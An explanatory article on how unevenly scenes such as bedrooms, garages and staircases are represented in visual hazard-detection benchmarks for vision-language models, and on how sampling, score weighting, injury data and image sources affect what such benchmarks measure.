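# Long-tailed scene distributions in visual safety benchmarks, and how to test models in rare environments

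## What a long-tailed scene distribution is and what it is said to test

A visual safety benchmark is a fixed collection of pictures or videos, with questions and reference answers, that researchers use to check whether an AI model notices physical danger. The models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In the basic task, a VLM gets a picture of a room and has to say whether the room is dangerous and why. Engineers want models that can do this for household robots, home inspection and monitoring building sites. Most pictures in these collections show bedrooms, living rooms and kitchens, and few show garages, laboratories or staircases. One large benchmark, TSHA (Trustworthy Safety Hazards Assessment, 2026), presents this imbalance as deliberate, on the grounds that the few unusual places help test whether models stay reliable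 outside the ordinary home.

### The task and the two ways to fail it

A hazard is a visible object or condition that could cause injury or damage. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples involving ordinary household objects: curtains beside a lit stove, an appliance in a sink, a coffee pot at the edge of a refrigerator, a banana on a hallway floor, and kitchen knives on a TV stand where a child can reach them. Each object becomes a hazard because of where it is, so a model has to do more than name the objects to complete the task.

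TSHA includes true-or-false, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice questions have four options, one of which can be "no hazard", while the open-ended questions require the model to find and describe every hazard. The open-ended format is probably the closest to real use, because a household robot wouldn't be given a list of possible hazards.

The miss rate is the share of real hazards, or of hazardous images, that a model fails to report. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe images that the model labels hazardous.

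Yao and colleagues had each VLM move through a simulated home for up to 20 steps and report whatever it judged dangerous. The models' main error was missing hazards, and every off-the-shelf model found less than a third of them. GLM-5V-Turbo found 17.8%, a miss rate of about 82%, although 58.9% of the hazards it reported were real. On F1, which combines those two percentages into a score out of 100, the best off-the-shelf model scored 34.7, while a human inspector who did 50 of the 1,000 tasks scored 98.0. The models may have missed some hazards because they didn't look in the right place. GPT-5.5, for example, spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and hardly walked. That wouldn't explain misses in a photograph that shows the hazard in plain view, so more evidence is needed before applying the 82% miss rate to photographs.

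False alarms can be just as lopsided. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested when two VLMs would warn that a machine might strike a worker, using pairs of construction scenes with the worker near the machine in one and far from it in the other. The models called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous. Their scores did reflect distance, with the near scene scoring higher in 79% and 73% of the pairs. But the worker's presence influenced the scores more than the worker's distance did (2.4 times more in one model, 3.2 times in the other), and when Zhou removed the worker, one model's rate of hazard calls fell to 11%. Zhou's explanation is that the models have learned to associate workers and heavy machines with danger, and that this association outweighs the visible distance.

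*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) reports a related confusion. It distinguishes hazards from anomalies, meaning things that do not fit their surroundings, and tests several VLMs on two datasets with several styles of prompt. The models often mistook anomalies for hazards. They may also raise more false alarms in places they have seldom seen, but the experiment does not show this, because an odd object in a familiar room is different from an unfamiliar room.

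If a test measures only the miss rate or only the false-alarm rate, a model can pass it by flagging everything or nothing. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the name, contains 438 videos of household robots doing something unsafe. Its hazard detection rate is the percentage of these videos that a model flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. Because every video contains a hazard, a model that flags everything scores 100%. *HomeSafe-Bench* partly guards against this by also measuring what share of the alerts falls between the first visible sign of trouble and the impact. A model that raises the alarm at the first frame loses points on this measure. Without safe videos, however, the test cannot be used to compute a false-alarm rate in the sense defined above. The simulated home inspections of Yao and colleagues have the same limitation, because every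 task contains between one and five hazards.

A reliable model has a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate in every scene, not just on average. The acceptable rates depend on the use. An inspector who reviews each report can tolerate false alarms that would make a robot useless. Keeping both rates low in every scene is the demanding part of this definition, and it is why the mix of scenes in a benchmark matters.

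### How the scenes in TSHA are spread

A scene label names the kind of place an image shows, such as kitchen, garage or staircase. When a few labels hold most of the examples and many labels hold few each, the distribution is long-tailed. TSHA's developers count 40,051 media items under 58 scene labels, and the spread looks like this:

| Scene labels | Media items | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
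| Bedroom | 7,959 | 20% |
| Living room | 6,724 | 17% |
| Kitchen | 4,950 | 12% |
| Bathroom | 2,242 | 6% |
| The seven others among the eleven largest | about 6,700 | 17% |
| The remaining 47 labels | about 11,500 | 29% |

Bedrooms, living rooms and kitchens together account for 49% of the items, and the eleven largest labels account for 71%. The other 47 labels average about 245 items each, roughly one for every 32 bedroom items, and some may have far fewer. An even spread would have given each label about 690.

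A common scene is a label with many examples in the dataset under discussion, and a rare scene is a label with few. These terms describe only the dataset, so a staircase can be rare even though many people climb one every day. TSHA lists balconies among the places beyond common homes, but they are one of only six locations in the videos of Pu and colleagues, along with the bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room and study. Kitchens are the third-largest label in TSHA but are not among those six locations.

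Researchers also speak of a long tail of hazards, which is easy to confuse with a long tail of scenes. Pu and colleagues drew on injury reports from a sample of about 100 US hospitals to cover unusual accidents. TSHA uses images from a generative model, partly to show fires and other events that would be unsafe to stage. A hazard can be rare in a common scene, such as a fire in a living room, or common in a rare scene, such as shoes left on a staircase. A benchmark could include thousands of pictures of rare hazards in living rooms without testing how a model performs anywhere else.

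The imbalance matters most when results are reported as a single pooled score, which is computed over all test items together and so gives common scenes the most weight. With TSHA's proportions, a model could fail every item in a tail scene of average size and lose only 0.6 of a percentage point. Consider a hypothetical model that answers correctly 90% of the time in each of the eleven largest scenes and 50% of the time in each of the other 47. Its pooled score would be about 78%, but its scene-averaged score, which counts each scene equally, would be about 58%. Its worst-scene score, the score in the scene where it does worst, would be 50%, the same as guessing on true/false questions.

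On a true/false question, a missed hazard and a false alarm lower a model's accuracy equally, so even an accuracy figure for each scene would not show how often the model makes each error. Reliability depends on both rates. To show them, a benchmark's developers would have to report results on hazardous and safe images separately for each scene.

### What TSHA's developers claim and what they have published

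The TSHA paper describes the skew as intentional. According to the paper, scenes of balconies, garages, laboratories, staircases, stores and storage rooms help test whether models stay reliable beyond common homes.

A benchmark without garages cannot reveal a failure in garages, however well balanced it is otherwise. The test set of Yao and colleagues has 250 tasks in each of four rooms, so no room dominates the pooled score. But all four rooms are in one simulated home, and a model's score there is no evidence of how it would perform in a laboratory or a shop. TSHA includes such places, which makes a wider test possible.

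The paper does not show whether the developers carried out this test, because it reports no accuracy by scene. Its model scores cover all scenes together, so readers cannot tell whether any model did better or worse in garages than in bedrooms. The developers also publish no scene counts for the 1,707-question test set. If the test set kept the proportions of the 40,051 items, it would have about 340 bedroom questions and about ten questions for an average label in the tail, so a single answer would change that label's accuracy by about ten percentage points. The actual proportions may well be different, and the test set could contain more garages than that or none.

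The question can't be settled from the 58 labels either, because they describe the source inventory, which is larger than the annotated release of checked questions and answers. Selection between the two stages can change the mix substantially. Yao and colleagues generated 3,042 candidate hazards in their simulated rooms, then used a VLM to discard those that were hard to see or unconvincing, which left 580, or 19%. A filter like this may remove a larger share of hazards from some rooms than from others. Their test set is even across rooms only because they later fixed the number of tasks for each room. The published counts for TSHA cover the material its developers gathered, so we can't tell from them how much of the tail remains in the questions that models answer.

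So the statement about rare scenes is a design aim and not a finding. It could be true. The developers may even hold the data that would settle it, since sorting existing answers by scene label takes no new images, provided that the test items carry the labels. (The scene counts above belong to the current version of the paper. A reader who comes across a total of 66,668 question-answer pairs is looking at the abstract of the first version, whose totals differ.)

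A rare scene also may not test whether a model can handle a kind of place it has never seen. TSHA includes both a training set and a test set, and part of the test set comes from the same pool of material as the training questions. If a developer fine-tunes a model on TSHA's training examples, and the annotated release kept some garages, the model will have seen a few garages already, and a good score on them would show that a few examples were enough. Yao and colleagues separated training from testing more strictly. They trained a small VLM on tasks in eight rooms from two simulated homes and tested it in four rooms of a third home, with different objects, where its F1 rose from 18.7 to 45.3. This is evidence about new layouts and objects, but not about kinds of place that no simulated home contains.

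A scene that is rare in TSHA may be common in the images an off-the-shelf model was trained on, and developers usually don't publish what those image collections contain. Laboratories, for example, could be well represented in a collection from the web. TSHA's counts measure only its own coverage of laboratories, so they can't be used to judge how unfamiliar a laboratory is to the model being tested.

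Even if the developers published accuracy by scene, the figures would need careful interpretation, because differences between scenes can also come from hazard type, image source or difficulty. The scene effect is the part of a difference in performance that is due to the place itself. Hazard type alone can produce very large differences. In the simulated homes of Yao and colleagues, GLM-5V-Turbo found 37.0% of the trip hazards and 0.3% of the child-safety hazards in the same four rooms. If a benchmark's staircase pictures mostly showed things to trip over, and its garage pictures mostly showed sharp tools within a child's reach, this model would look much better on staircases than in garages, even if the place itself made no difference.

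## Choosing how much of each scene to include

Benchmark developers choose, deliberately or by default, what share of the images each scene gets. They can keep the proportions found in the available images, match the share of time people spend in each scene, match each scene's share of injuries, or give every scene the same number of images. The choice changes what the pooled score means and can change which model scores highest.

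### Four ways to set the mix

The easiest way to choose a scene mix is to accept whatever the available images provide. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Static and Plugged* for StaticEmbodiedBench, which tests how well VLMs perceive and plan for robots. They took more than 300,000 video frames from five existing datasets, kept about 4,000 that a GPT-based classifier rated as suitable for their question types, and ended up with 1,000 tasks after human review. The classifier rated frames by the questions they could support, not by the places they showed. The scene mix therefore depended on the source datasets and the filter, and apparently nobody aimed for a particular share of kitchens or laboratories. This approach gives developers a large and varied collection, but the pooled score describes performance on a mix that may not match any real home or workplace.

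One reason to match a benchmark's scenes to how people spend their time is that a household robot sees each room roughly in proportion to the hours it spends there. If the benchmark copies those proportions, the pooled score estimates how often the robot would be wrong on an ordinary day. *EgoSafe* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of first-person videos about thefts and fights rather than household hazards, gives a similar reason for its mix. Its scenes are 45% indoor, 40% outdoor and 15% semi-open, which the paper says closely mirrors everyday human activity. It cites no time-use data for this, and the indoor share looks low, since someone who sleeps for eight hours and works at a desk for eight spends at least two-thirds of the day indoors. Chen and colleagues also staged all 250 source videos from scripts and favoured narrow corridors and dimly lit paths because these are hard to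 film clearly. That is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but it makes the mix less like daily life.

A hazard detector exists to prevent injuries, which is an argument for basing the mix of scenes on where injuries happen instead of where people spend their time. People spend a few minutes a day on stairs, so a mix based on time would include hardly any staircases, however many people fall there. Pu and colleagues used injury data for some of the hazards in their videos, but not for the locations. The data came from hospital reports in the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a US database of visits to emergency departments. Their six locations leave out both the stairs and the kitchen.

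Giving every scene equal weight requires no outside data and keeps common scenes from dominating the result. The test by Yao and colleagues, for example, has 250 tasks per room. Equal numbers were easy to reach because the developers composed the tasks in a simulator, combining a pool of at most 580 single hazards into 1,000 tasks with 3,000 hazard instances. Each hazard therefore appears at least five times on average, and rooms with the same number of tasks may still differ in how varied their hazards are.

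Equal weighting also depends on how finely the developers divide the scenes. If they split "bathroom" into "bathroom" and "toilet", the two together count about twice as much as the original label did. With TSHA's 58 labels, each would get 1.7% of the total, and a gym would count as much as a kitchen. Equal weighting may suit a test of breadth, but it would be a poor estimate of how a model performs in someone's home.

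### How much of a skew is chosen

Developers can defend an uneven mix of scenes as realistic, as cheaper, or as a way to keep the overall score stable. TSHA is useful for testing the first two reasons because its paper describes both the skew and where the images came from.

Much of the skew that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe as intentional in *TSHA* seems to be inherited from its sources. Of the 32,634 media items in the training set, 35% come from existing indoor datasets and 32% are frames from internet videos of daily life at home, so other people had already chosen what to record for about two-thirds of the material. The internet frames come from only 60 videos, with an average of 216 frames extracted from each, so the homes and filming habits of a few people could shift the scene counts substantially.

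Another 11% of the items are photographs by 20 volunteers. Yu and colleagues asked the volunteers for ordinary indoor places, such as bedrooms, kitchens and offices, which would tend to add to the common scenes. The developers had the most control over the generated images, which make up about 22% of the items including panoramas, but they used these mainly to add rare hazards rather than rare scenes.

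Yu and colleagues appear to have chosen not to correct the skew. They could have discarded surplus bedrooms or generated more staircases, but their account of the data collection mentions no target for any scene. Leaving an inherited skew in place may be a good decision, though it gives no reason to think that the resulting shares are right for any particular use.

Realism is also a weaker justification for a scene mix than it sounds. TSHA has more laundry-room items than corridor or dining-room items, and more gyms than offices, which doesn't match how most households live. A mix can only be realistic for some population. A flat on one floor has no stairs, and a robot that inspects school laboratories will never see a bedroom. Developers who claim their mix is realistic should be able to name the homes or workplaces it represents and cite measurements of them.

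Cost is a better reason for including few pictures of a scene, but only for some kinds of image. Xiao and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 0.1 seconds per picture, against about 10 seconds per sample in a simulator or on a real robot, so a thousand extra staircase pictures would take less than two minutes. The expense is in obtaining and checking the pictures, and it is real when someone has to get permission to photograph a laboratory. It mostly disappears with generated images, since a picture of a garage should cost about as much to generate as a picture of a kitchen, so cost doesn't explain why a benchmark made entirely of generated images has few garages.

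### Why a rare scene barely moves the average

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, write down the arithmetic behind the pooled score. Their model plans short walking routes from street-level video, and they wanted to know which situations it handled badly. They express its average risk as

R(f) = Σ p(z) · r_f(z), summed over all z

Xia and colleagues define z as a pattern that combines the camera's view with the walker's movement, but the formula works equally well if z is a scene label. Then p(z) is the share of the test that shows scene z, r_f(z) is the error rate of model f in that scene, and R(f) is the model's error rate over the whole test. Each scene adds its error rate multiplied by its share to R(f). Xia and colleagues point out that a pattern with a high error rate can add very little to the average if it is rare.

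Suppose a model misses 10% of the hazards in common rooms and 40% of those on stairs.

| Weight given to stairs | Contribution of common rooms | Contribution of stairs | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 points | 0.4 points | 10.3% |
| 10% | 9.0 points | 4.0 points | 13% |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 20.0 points | 25% |

Every row describes the same model. Its miss rate is four times as high on stairs as in common rooms, but when stairs make up 1% of the benchmark, the overall miss rate is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the rate for common rooms.

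This also affects what developers are likely to work on. If stairs make up 1% of the benchmark, eliminating every miss there would lower the overall miss rate by 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the miss rate in common rooms from 10% to 9.6% would have the same effect and is probably much easier, so a team that wants a better pooled score has an incentive to ignore the stairs.

The weights can change which model ranks higher. A second invented model misses 11% of hazards in common rooms and 15% on stairs. With stairs weighted at 1%, its overall miss rate is 11.0%, worse than the original model's 10.3%. With stairs at 10%, its rate is 11.4%, better than the original's 13%. The ranking changes when stairs have a weight of just under 4%. People fitting out single-storey flats and people fitting out houses for the elderly could therefore reasonably prefer different models based on the same results.

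A scene's rarity does not determine its difficulty. Xia and colleagues measure rarity by how often particular objects and movements occur in their videos, and difficulty by the size of a particular model's planning errors. A developer who adds garages to a test therefore makes it broader, but has to run the models to find out whether it is also harder.

The formula also partly supports the argument that a skewed mix keeps the overall score stable. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 hazardous images, 990 from common rooms and 10 from stairs, and a model has the miss rates of the first invented model. If the developers drew the images at random within each scene, the standard error of the pooled miss rate, meaning its typical error due to chance in which images were drawn, would be about 1.0 percentage point. If they counted the ten staircase images as half of the total score, the standard error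 would rise to almost 8 points, and swapping a single staircase image could change the score noticeably.

But the developers could avoid this by collecting 500 images of each kind. The standard error of the overall score would then be about 1.3 points, whether they weighted the kinds equally or counted stairs as 1% of the test. If they care how the model does on stairs, the skewed sample seems the worse choice, because it lowers that error by only about 0.3 of a point and leaves them just ten images of stairs to judge from.

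### The mixes developers have used

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear breakdown by scene. It presents a safety filter for household robots, a small VLM that takes an image and the robot's next intended action as input and judges whether the action is risky. For example, watering a plant is normally safe, but not if there is a power strip underneath. The training set, EMBHazard, has about 15,100 image-action pairs, and the main test set, EMBGuardTest, has 329 real-world images.

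Kitchens make up 45.6% of EMBHazard and 40.1% of EMBGuardTest, while garages make up 1.9% and 3.3%. In the test set, that works out to 132 kitchen images and 11 garage images. Neither set has a scene label for staircases, although some staircase images may be labelled "hallway/entry" or "general indoor". Choi and colleagues report gathering test images in laboratories, but their breakdown has no laboratory label, so it can't be used to calculate a result for them.

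EMBHazard has a shortage of garages at least partly because Choi and colleagues chose the hazards before the rooms. They began with seven types of risk, such as fire, electricity and cuts, and defined 24 ways in which these risks arise. Human experts wrote some scenarios for each of the 24, and a language model produced further variants. The developers then added the most plausible room for each hazard, such as a kitchen for a fire or a bathroom for a slippery floor, so the list of hazards did much to determine the mix of rooms. A shortage of garage photographs can't be the cause, because all the images come from a generative model.

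This approach is reasonable because the pictures look natural and the hazards make sense where they are, but changing the weight of a room also changes the weight of the hazards found there. If fires mostly appear in kitchens, giving kitchens more weight also gives fires more weight, even if no one intended it.

For EMBGuardTest, five of the researchers instead devised real scenes covering each type of risk, without reusing scene configurations from the training set. The share of kitchen scenes is still similar to the training set's, but offices rise from 0.7% to 9.7% and living rooms fall from 19.3% to 10.9%, perhaps because of where the researchers could easily take pictures. In a further test set of 563 examples held out from EMBHazard, 22% are labelled "general indoor". That label names no room, so those examples can't later be reweighted by room.

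These differences make pooled scores from separate benchmarks hard to compare. Kitchens count for two-fifths of the score on EMBGuardTest and for nothing on the videos of Pu and colleagues, so a model that is weak in kitchens could do badly on the first and well on the second. In the tests of Yao and colleagues, each of the four rooms counts for a quarter of the score. EgoSafe's headline figures give only the shares of indoor, outdoor and semi-open places, which don't separate staircases from bedrooms.

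### Where people get hurt at home

Choi and colleagues remark that the kitchen, their most common scene, is also where the most household accidents happen, but they give no source. The claim is worth checking because, if true, it would support their mix of scenes as one that reflects where injuries happen.

In European figures, the living room ranks first instead. IKEA's *Guide to a safer life at home* quotes an analysis that EuroSafe, an injury-prevention association, made for the company using a European injury database for 2008 to 2018. In that analysis, 35% of accidents around the home happened in the living room, 17% in the kitchen and 9% in the garden. The guide is a retailer's safety page with little detail about the method, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But *Facts and figures*, from the British charity the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), also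 reports that more accidents happen in the living room than anywhere else in the home.

*Relationship between location and activity in injurious falls*, a smaller study in a geriatric medicine journal, lists 333 falls that caused injury, 129 of them inside the person's own home. Stairs were the most common location in the home, with 36 falls, followed by the living room with 31. The kitchen and cellar together had 12. The table shows these figures beside the scene shares from Choi and colleagues.

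| Place | EMBHazard | EMBGuardTest | Accidents, EuroSafe analysis for IKEA | Injurious falls inside the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 45.6% | 40.1% | 17% | 9% (with cellar) |
| Living room | 19.3% | 10.9% | 35% | 24% |
| Bedroom | 13.0% | 14.6% | not listed | 14% |
| Bathroom | 8.7% | 12.8% | not listed | 11% |
| Hallway | 5.5% | 3.3% | not listed | 14% |
| Stairs | no label | no label | not listed | 28% |

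The falls data isn't enough on its own, because it leaves out burns, cuts and poisonings, many of which presumably happen in kitchens, and because older people fall in different ways from children. But the EuroSafe analysis covers a wider range of accidents and still has twice as many in the living room as in the kitchen.

American data are harder to use for this purpose than their size suggests. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, which uses NEISS, estimates that stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in 3,101,789 injuries treated in emergency departments in 2024, or 69% of injuries in its category for home structures and construction. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs NEISS, also ranks this group first among all products, based on reports that year from 77 of the 100 sampled hospitals.

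The group behind the three million figure includes floors as well as stairs, so it could include falls in kitchens. The National Safety Council also warns that the product involved may not have caused the injury. The tables in CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* sort injuries by product or activity, so a benchmark developer can't use them to find the share that happened in kitchens. The tables also cover only injuries treated in emergency departments. CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* uses a statistical model to estimate injuries treated elsewhere.

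The American figures show that falls on stairs and floors are a very large problem, but not how the injuries divide between rooms. The European figures do show this, and they contradict the remark about kitchens. The remark would be easier to defend if it were about severity. Issues Online's *Staying safe at home*, which reports RoSPA's findings at second hand, says that most accidents happen in the living or dining room but that the most serious tend to happen in the kitchen and on the stairs. That would justify including many kitchen scenes, but it would equally justify including staircases, which EMBHazard has no label for.

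According to RoSPA's *Home is where danger lies, warns new report* (2024), 55% of accidental deaths in the UK result from accidents at home and 0.6% from accidents at work. A benchmark that weighted places by deaths would therefore give almost no weight to laboratories and other workplaces. This would make no sense for testing a laboratory robot, because the test should reflect how people get hurt in laboratories, whatever their share of national deaths.

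Injury counts also partly reflect where people spend their time. IKEA attributes the living room's high share of injuries to families spending the most time together there. The pandemic year 2020 offers some indirect support. The National Safety Council reports that product injuries treated in emergency departments fell by 18% that year, with the largest decreases in sports injuries.

Places with similar numbers of falls can have very different risks per minute. Suppose the people in the falls study spent ten minutes a day on the stairs and three hours in the living room. The two places had similar numbers of falls, so a minute on the stairs would have been about 21 times as dangerous. A mix based on time would still include 18 times as many images of the living room as of the stairs.

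Another problem with using injury data is that hospitals count people who got hurt, but a VLM can only warn about what is visible in the picture. Some people fall on stairs because they are dizzy or in a hurry, and a photograph of the empty staircase would show nothing wrong. The published totals don't separate these injuries from those caused by something a camera could have seen beforehand, such as a loose carpet or a toy on a step. Injury data are therefore a rough guide to how much each place matters and can't supply exact percentages.

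### Keep the sampling mix apart from the reporting weights

Most of the difficulty comes from using one set of proportions for two purposes. Developers need enough images of each scene to measure how well a model does there, and they may also want a single score that reflects how much each scene matters to somebody. If a scene's share of the images is also its weight in the score, scenes that are hard to photograph will barely affect the score.

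It is better to choose the sampling mix and the reporting weights separately. Developers first collect enough examples of each scene to measure its error rate, which may well mean similar numbers for kitchens and staircases. They then average these rates, using weights that suit the purpose. In the formula of Xia and colleagues, this means replacing p(z), the scene's share of the dataset, with a chosen weight w(z), where the weights add up to 1.

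If the weights follow time, stairs might get 1%, or about ten minutes of a sixteen-hour waking day, and the invented model from before would have an overall miss rate of 10.3%. If the weights follow the falls study, stairs would get 28%, and the overall miss rate would be 18.4%. With equal weights for stairs and common rooms, it would be 25%. All three figures come from the same test images and the same two error rates, and anyone who has those rates can calculate the overall miss rate for their own building.

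Misses and false alarms may need different scene weights. Misses matter where hazards lead to injuries, so it makes sense to weight the miss rate by injuries in each scene. False alarms annoy people wherever the camera is running, and nothing is wrong most of the time, so it is better to weight the false-alarm rate by time spent in each scene. For a household robot, stairs could reasonably have a large weight in the miss rate and a tiny one in the false-alarm rate.

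Reweighting requires at least some images of each scene, and preferably more than a handful. Xia and colleagues removed clips of people using stairs, doorways and lifts before they looked for rare situations, because their model plans routes on level ground. That is reasonable for their purpose, but reweighting their data can't produce a result for stairs.

Developers should also set and publish the weights before they run any models, because the weights can determine which model ranks first. Otherwise, a developer who favours one model could search for weights that put it first.

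## Obtaining images of rare environments

Developers can get images of rare environments from older datasets, home videos, volunteers, simulators, generative models or cameras in real buildings. These sources differ in image quality, in the hazards they show and in their proportion of safe scenes. If most images of an environment come from one source, differences in scores between environments may be caused by the source.

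### What a scene label records

Yu and colleagues give every item in TSHA one primary scene label. One label is enough for an ordinary kitchen, but many rare places are harder to classify. A garage with a workbench and a table saw is also a workshop, and the landing at the top of a staircase is also part of a corridor. TSHA has separate labels for closets and storage rooms, but a walk-in cupboard full of boxes could go under either.

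Yu and colleagues classify overlapping hazards by the main way someone would get hurt or something would fail, so a shelf leaning over a bed counts as a falling-object hazard. They publish no such rule for places, and this matters most for rare scenes. If 5% of TSHA's 1,084 corridor items were really landings, moving those 54 items to "staircase" would barely change the corridor count, but it would add about a fifth to a tail label of average size.

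Combining datasets makes the labels even less consistent. The category list that Princeton University hosts for SUN, an older collection of scene photographs, includes staircases, physics laboratories and indoor parking garages. A developer who files "parking garage" under "garage" would mix multi-storey car parks with home garages, even though their hazards are quite different.

A generated image's label may record only what the developers asked for. In *GuardianBench*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,512 household scenes, each with one safe and one dangerous instruction for a robot. They chose one of eight locations before generating each picture, and their published location counts are based on those choices, including 137 basements and 154 balconies. A picture requested as a basement is therefore counted as one even if it looks like an ordinary laundry room.

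A simple check is to have two people label the place from the picture alone, with a second label allowed where they need one. Their agreement rate should be published separately for each scene, because an overall rate would mostly reflect common scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

### Older datasets and the rare rooms in TSHA

TSHA is a good case for comparing sources because Yu and colleagues publish the number of media items from each one.

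| Source | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Existing indoor datasets | 11,429 | 196 |
| Frames from internet videos | 10,529 | 148 |
| Generated images | 6,852 | 105 |
| Volunteers' photographs | 3,517 | 51 |
| Generated panoramas | 307 | 307 |
| Generated videos | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 32,634 | 1,207 |

Generated media make up 22% of the training items but 67% of the test items. Open-ended questions are the format closest to real use, but all 707 in the test set are about generated videos or generated panoramas. The true/false and multiple-choice questions are about the 500 still images. A low score on the open-ended questions therefore doesn't show whether a model has trouble with the format or with the generated media.

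Yu and colleagues describe the panoramas as reserved for evaluation, but they also list 307 panoramas in the training set, the same number as in the test set. These could be different panoramas, or the same ones counted twice.

Older scene datasets are probably the easiest source of rare rooms, because their compilers set out to cover many kinds of places. TSHA draws on NYU v2 and on MIT Indoor Scenes, from 2009. Quattoni and Torralba report in *CVPR Indoor Scene Recognition* that the MIT collection has 15,620 images in 67 categories, with at least 100 images in each. The categories include garages, wet laboratories, staircases, gyms, closets, corridors and several kinds of shop.

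The average MIT category has about 233 images, and the average tail label in TSHA has about 245 items, so a single MIT category could supply most of a rare label in TSHA. Yu and colleagues don't publish a table of scenes by source, so readers can only infer whether this happened.

The inference is strongest for laboratories. Videos of daily life at home seldom show one, and the volunteers photographed ordinary homes and workplaces. The remaining sources are the older datasets and the generated images, which Yu and colleagues used mainly for severe hazards. The inference is weaker for garages and staircases, because home videos could easily show those.

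If the inference is right, TSHA's laboratory images differ from its bedroom images in more than the type of room. The laboratory photographs are from 2009 or earlier, so the equipment and image quality are dated, and VLM developers have had many years to include the photographs in training data. More importantly, Yu and colleagues say the existing datasets supply many ordinary scenes without hazards, so the laboratory photographs could be mostly of safe scenes. A model that rarely reports hazards would then look accurate in laboratories, and a model fine-tuned on TSHA could learn to treat laboratories as safe.

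Scene, source and correct answer vary together, so scores broken down by scene can't show which of them affects performance. A developer with the source records could check for this confound in an afternoon by counting the items for each combination of the three.

Yu and colleagues compared the sources by training models on one source at a time (the older datasets, internet frames, generated images or volunteers' photographs) and testing them on five general benchmarks. The smallest model's average score rose from 60.1 to between 61.2 and 61.4 with any one source, and to 61.7 with the full training set. None of the five benchmarks is about safety, so these results don't show which source helps a model find hazards in a garage.

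### Frames from home videos

Yu and colleagues use frames from home videos because they show clutter, motion blur and awkward camera angles. But the many frames in a video show very few places. TSHA averages 216 frames per video, so a video tour of one garage would supply almost as many items as an average tail label contains.

Yu and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring frames are. Only 0.008% were exact duplicates, or about one frame in the whole set. To find near-duplicates, they used dHash, which reduces each picture to a small grey grid, records whether each cell is darker than its neighbour, and compares the resulting strings of ones and zeros. They found that 8.16% of adjacent frames were near-duplicates under a strict limit on how many digits could differ, rising to 33.10% under looser limits.

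Even the higher figure for the overlap is too low, because two frames taken from opposite ends of a garage have very different hashes but show the same petrol can on the same shelf. Removing near-duplicates would therefore leave many views of a few places.

Near-duplicates are especially harmful when one frame is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, because a fine-tuned model may recognise the room. The 148 test frames probably come from the same 60 videos as the training frames. Yu and colleagues grouped frames by video for the similarity audit, but don't report assigning each video to only one of the two sets.

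One result looks like a sign of such leakage. After training on TSHA, MiniCPM, a small VLM, answered 499 of the 500 multiple-choice questions correctly (99.8%), up from 89.0% before. Two human auditors found errors in 1.1% and 4.3% of a sample of labels. If the answer key for these questions has errors at similar rates, between 5 and 21 answers are wrong, and a model that judged only by the picture should have disagreed with more than one of them.

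Recognising rooms is probably not the main reason, though. The trained model scored 89.1% on the true/false questions, which use the same 500 pictures. It seems more likely that the model learned how the wrong options are worded, since GPT-4o drafted the questions in both sets. Developers can rule out the leakage by assigning whole videos, preferably whole buildings, to either training or testing.

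### Photographs from volunteers and developers

Volunteers can supply current photographs of real places, and developers can ask them for the specific scenes they lack. TSHA's volunteers, however, photographed ordinary rooms. They took about 178 pictures each, so many presumably show the same homes and offices.

Choi and colleagues' EMBGuardTest had even fewer photographers. Its five researchers took the pictures in their own homes and surroundings, an average of 66 each. They also made several versions of each situation. In one the robot's action triggers a hazard, in another a second hazard is present, and in others the action is harmless or the hazard is gone. The labels are reliable because the person who wrote each one had arranged the objects. But with only five photographers, the 11 garage pictures could come from one or two garages, and a model's score on them may reflect those garages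 as much as garages in general.

The main argument for simulated and generated pictures is that some hazards, such as a living room on fire, are too dangerous to stage. People can safely photograph others, such as a knife at the edge of a table or a cable across a stair.

### Simulators and generated images

In a simulator, the developer knows the position of every object and can remove a single hazard without changing the rest of the room. But a simulator contains only the rooms somebody has modelled, and they may not look real. For this reason, Yu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on simulated scenes.

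Pu and colleagues steered robots by hand through dangerous actions in a simulator called BEHAVIOR, and generated more videos with Google's Veo 3.1, discarding those that broke physical laws. They also wrote versions of each cause of danger for all six of their locations. This weakens the link between hazard and room, although some hazards will always look more natural in some rooms than in others.

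Choi and colleagues' pipeline for EMBHazard does the opposite. It has six steps:

1. Experts wrote five to ten scenarios for each of the 24 ways in which a risk can arise, GPT-5.1 added variants, and the researchers checked the resulting 2,400 scenarios for realism.
2. GPT-5.1 turned each scenario into a scene graph, a list of objects and their relationships, such as a power strip beneath a plant pot.
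3. The developers added the most plausible room for the hazard.
4. They made variants by adding harmless objects, adding another hazard that fits the same room, removing the hazard, or changing the robot's action. This produced about 17,000 scenarios.
5. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each scene, and a Google image model generated a picture from it.
6. GPT-5.1 wrote a question about each hazardous relationship, such as whether the outlet is beneath the plant pot, and checked the picture for the answer. The developers kept a picture only if it showed every relationship correctly, which left 15,100 image-action pairs with 8,700 different images.

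Placing each hazard in its most plausible room makes hazard type correlated with scene, and the extra hazards strengthen the correlation because they also have to fit the room. A model trained on these images can learn to predict fire in kitchens and slips in bathrooms from the room rather than from the stove or the floor. A test with the same correlation can't reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer. A better design would put each hazard in every room where it could reasonably occur. For example, a frayed cable would appear in bedrooms, garages and laboratories.

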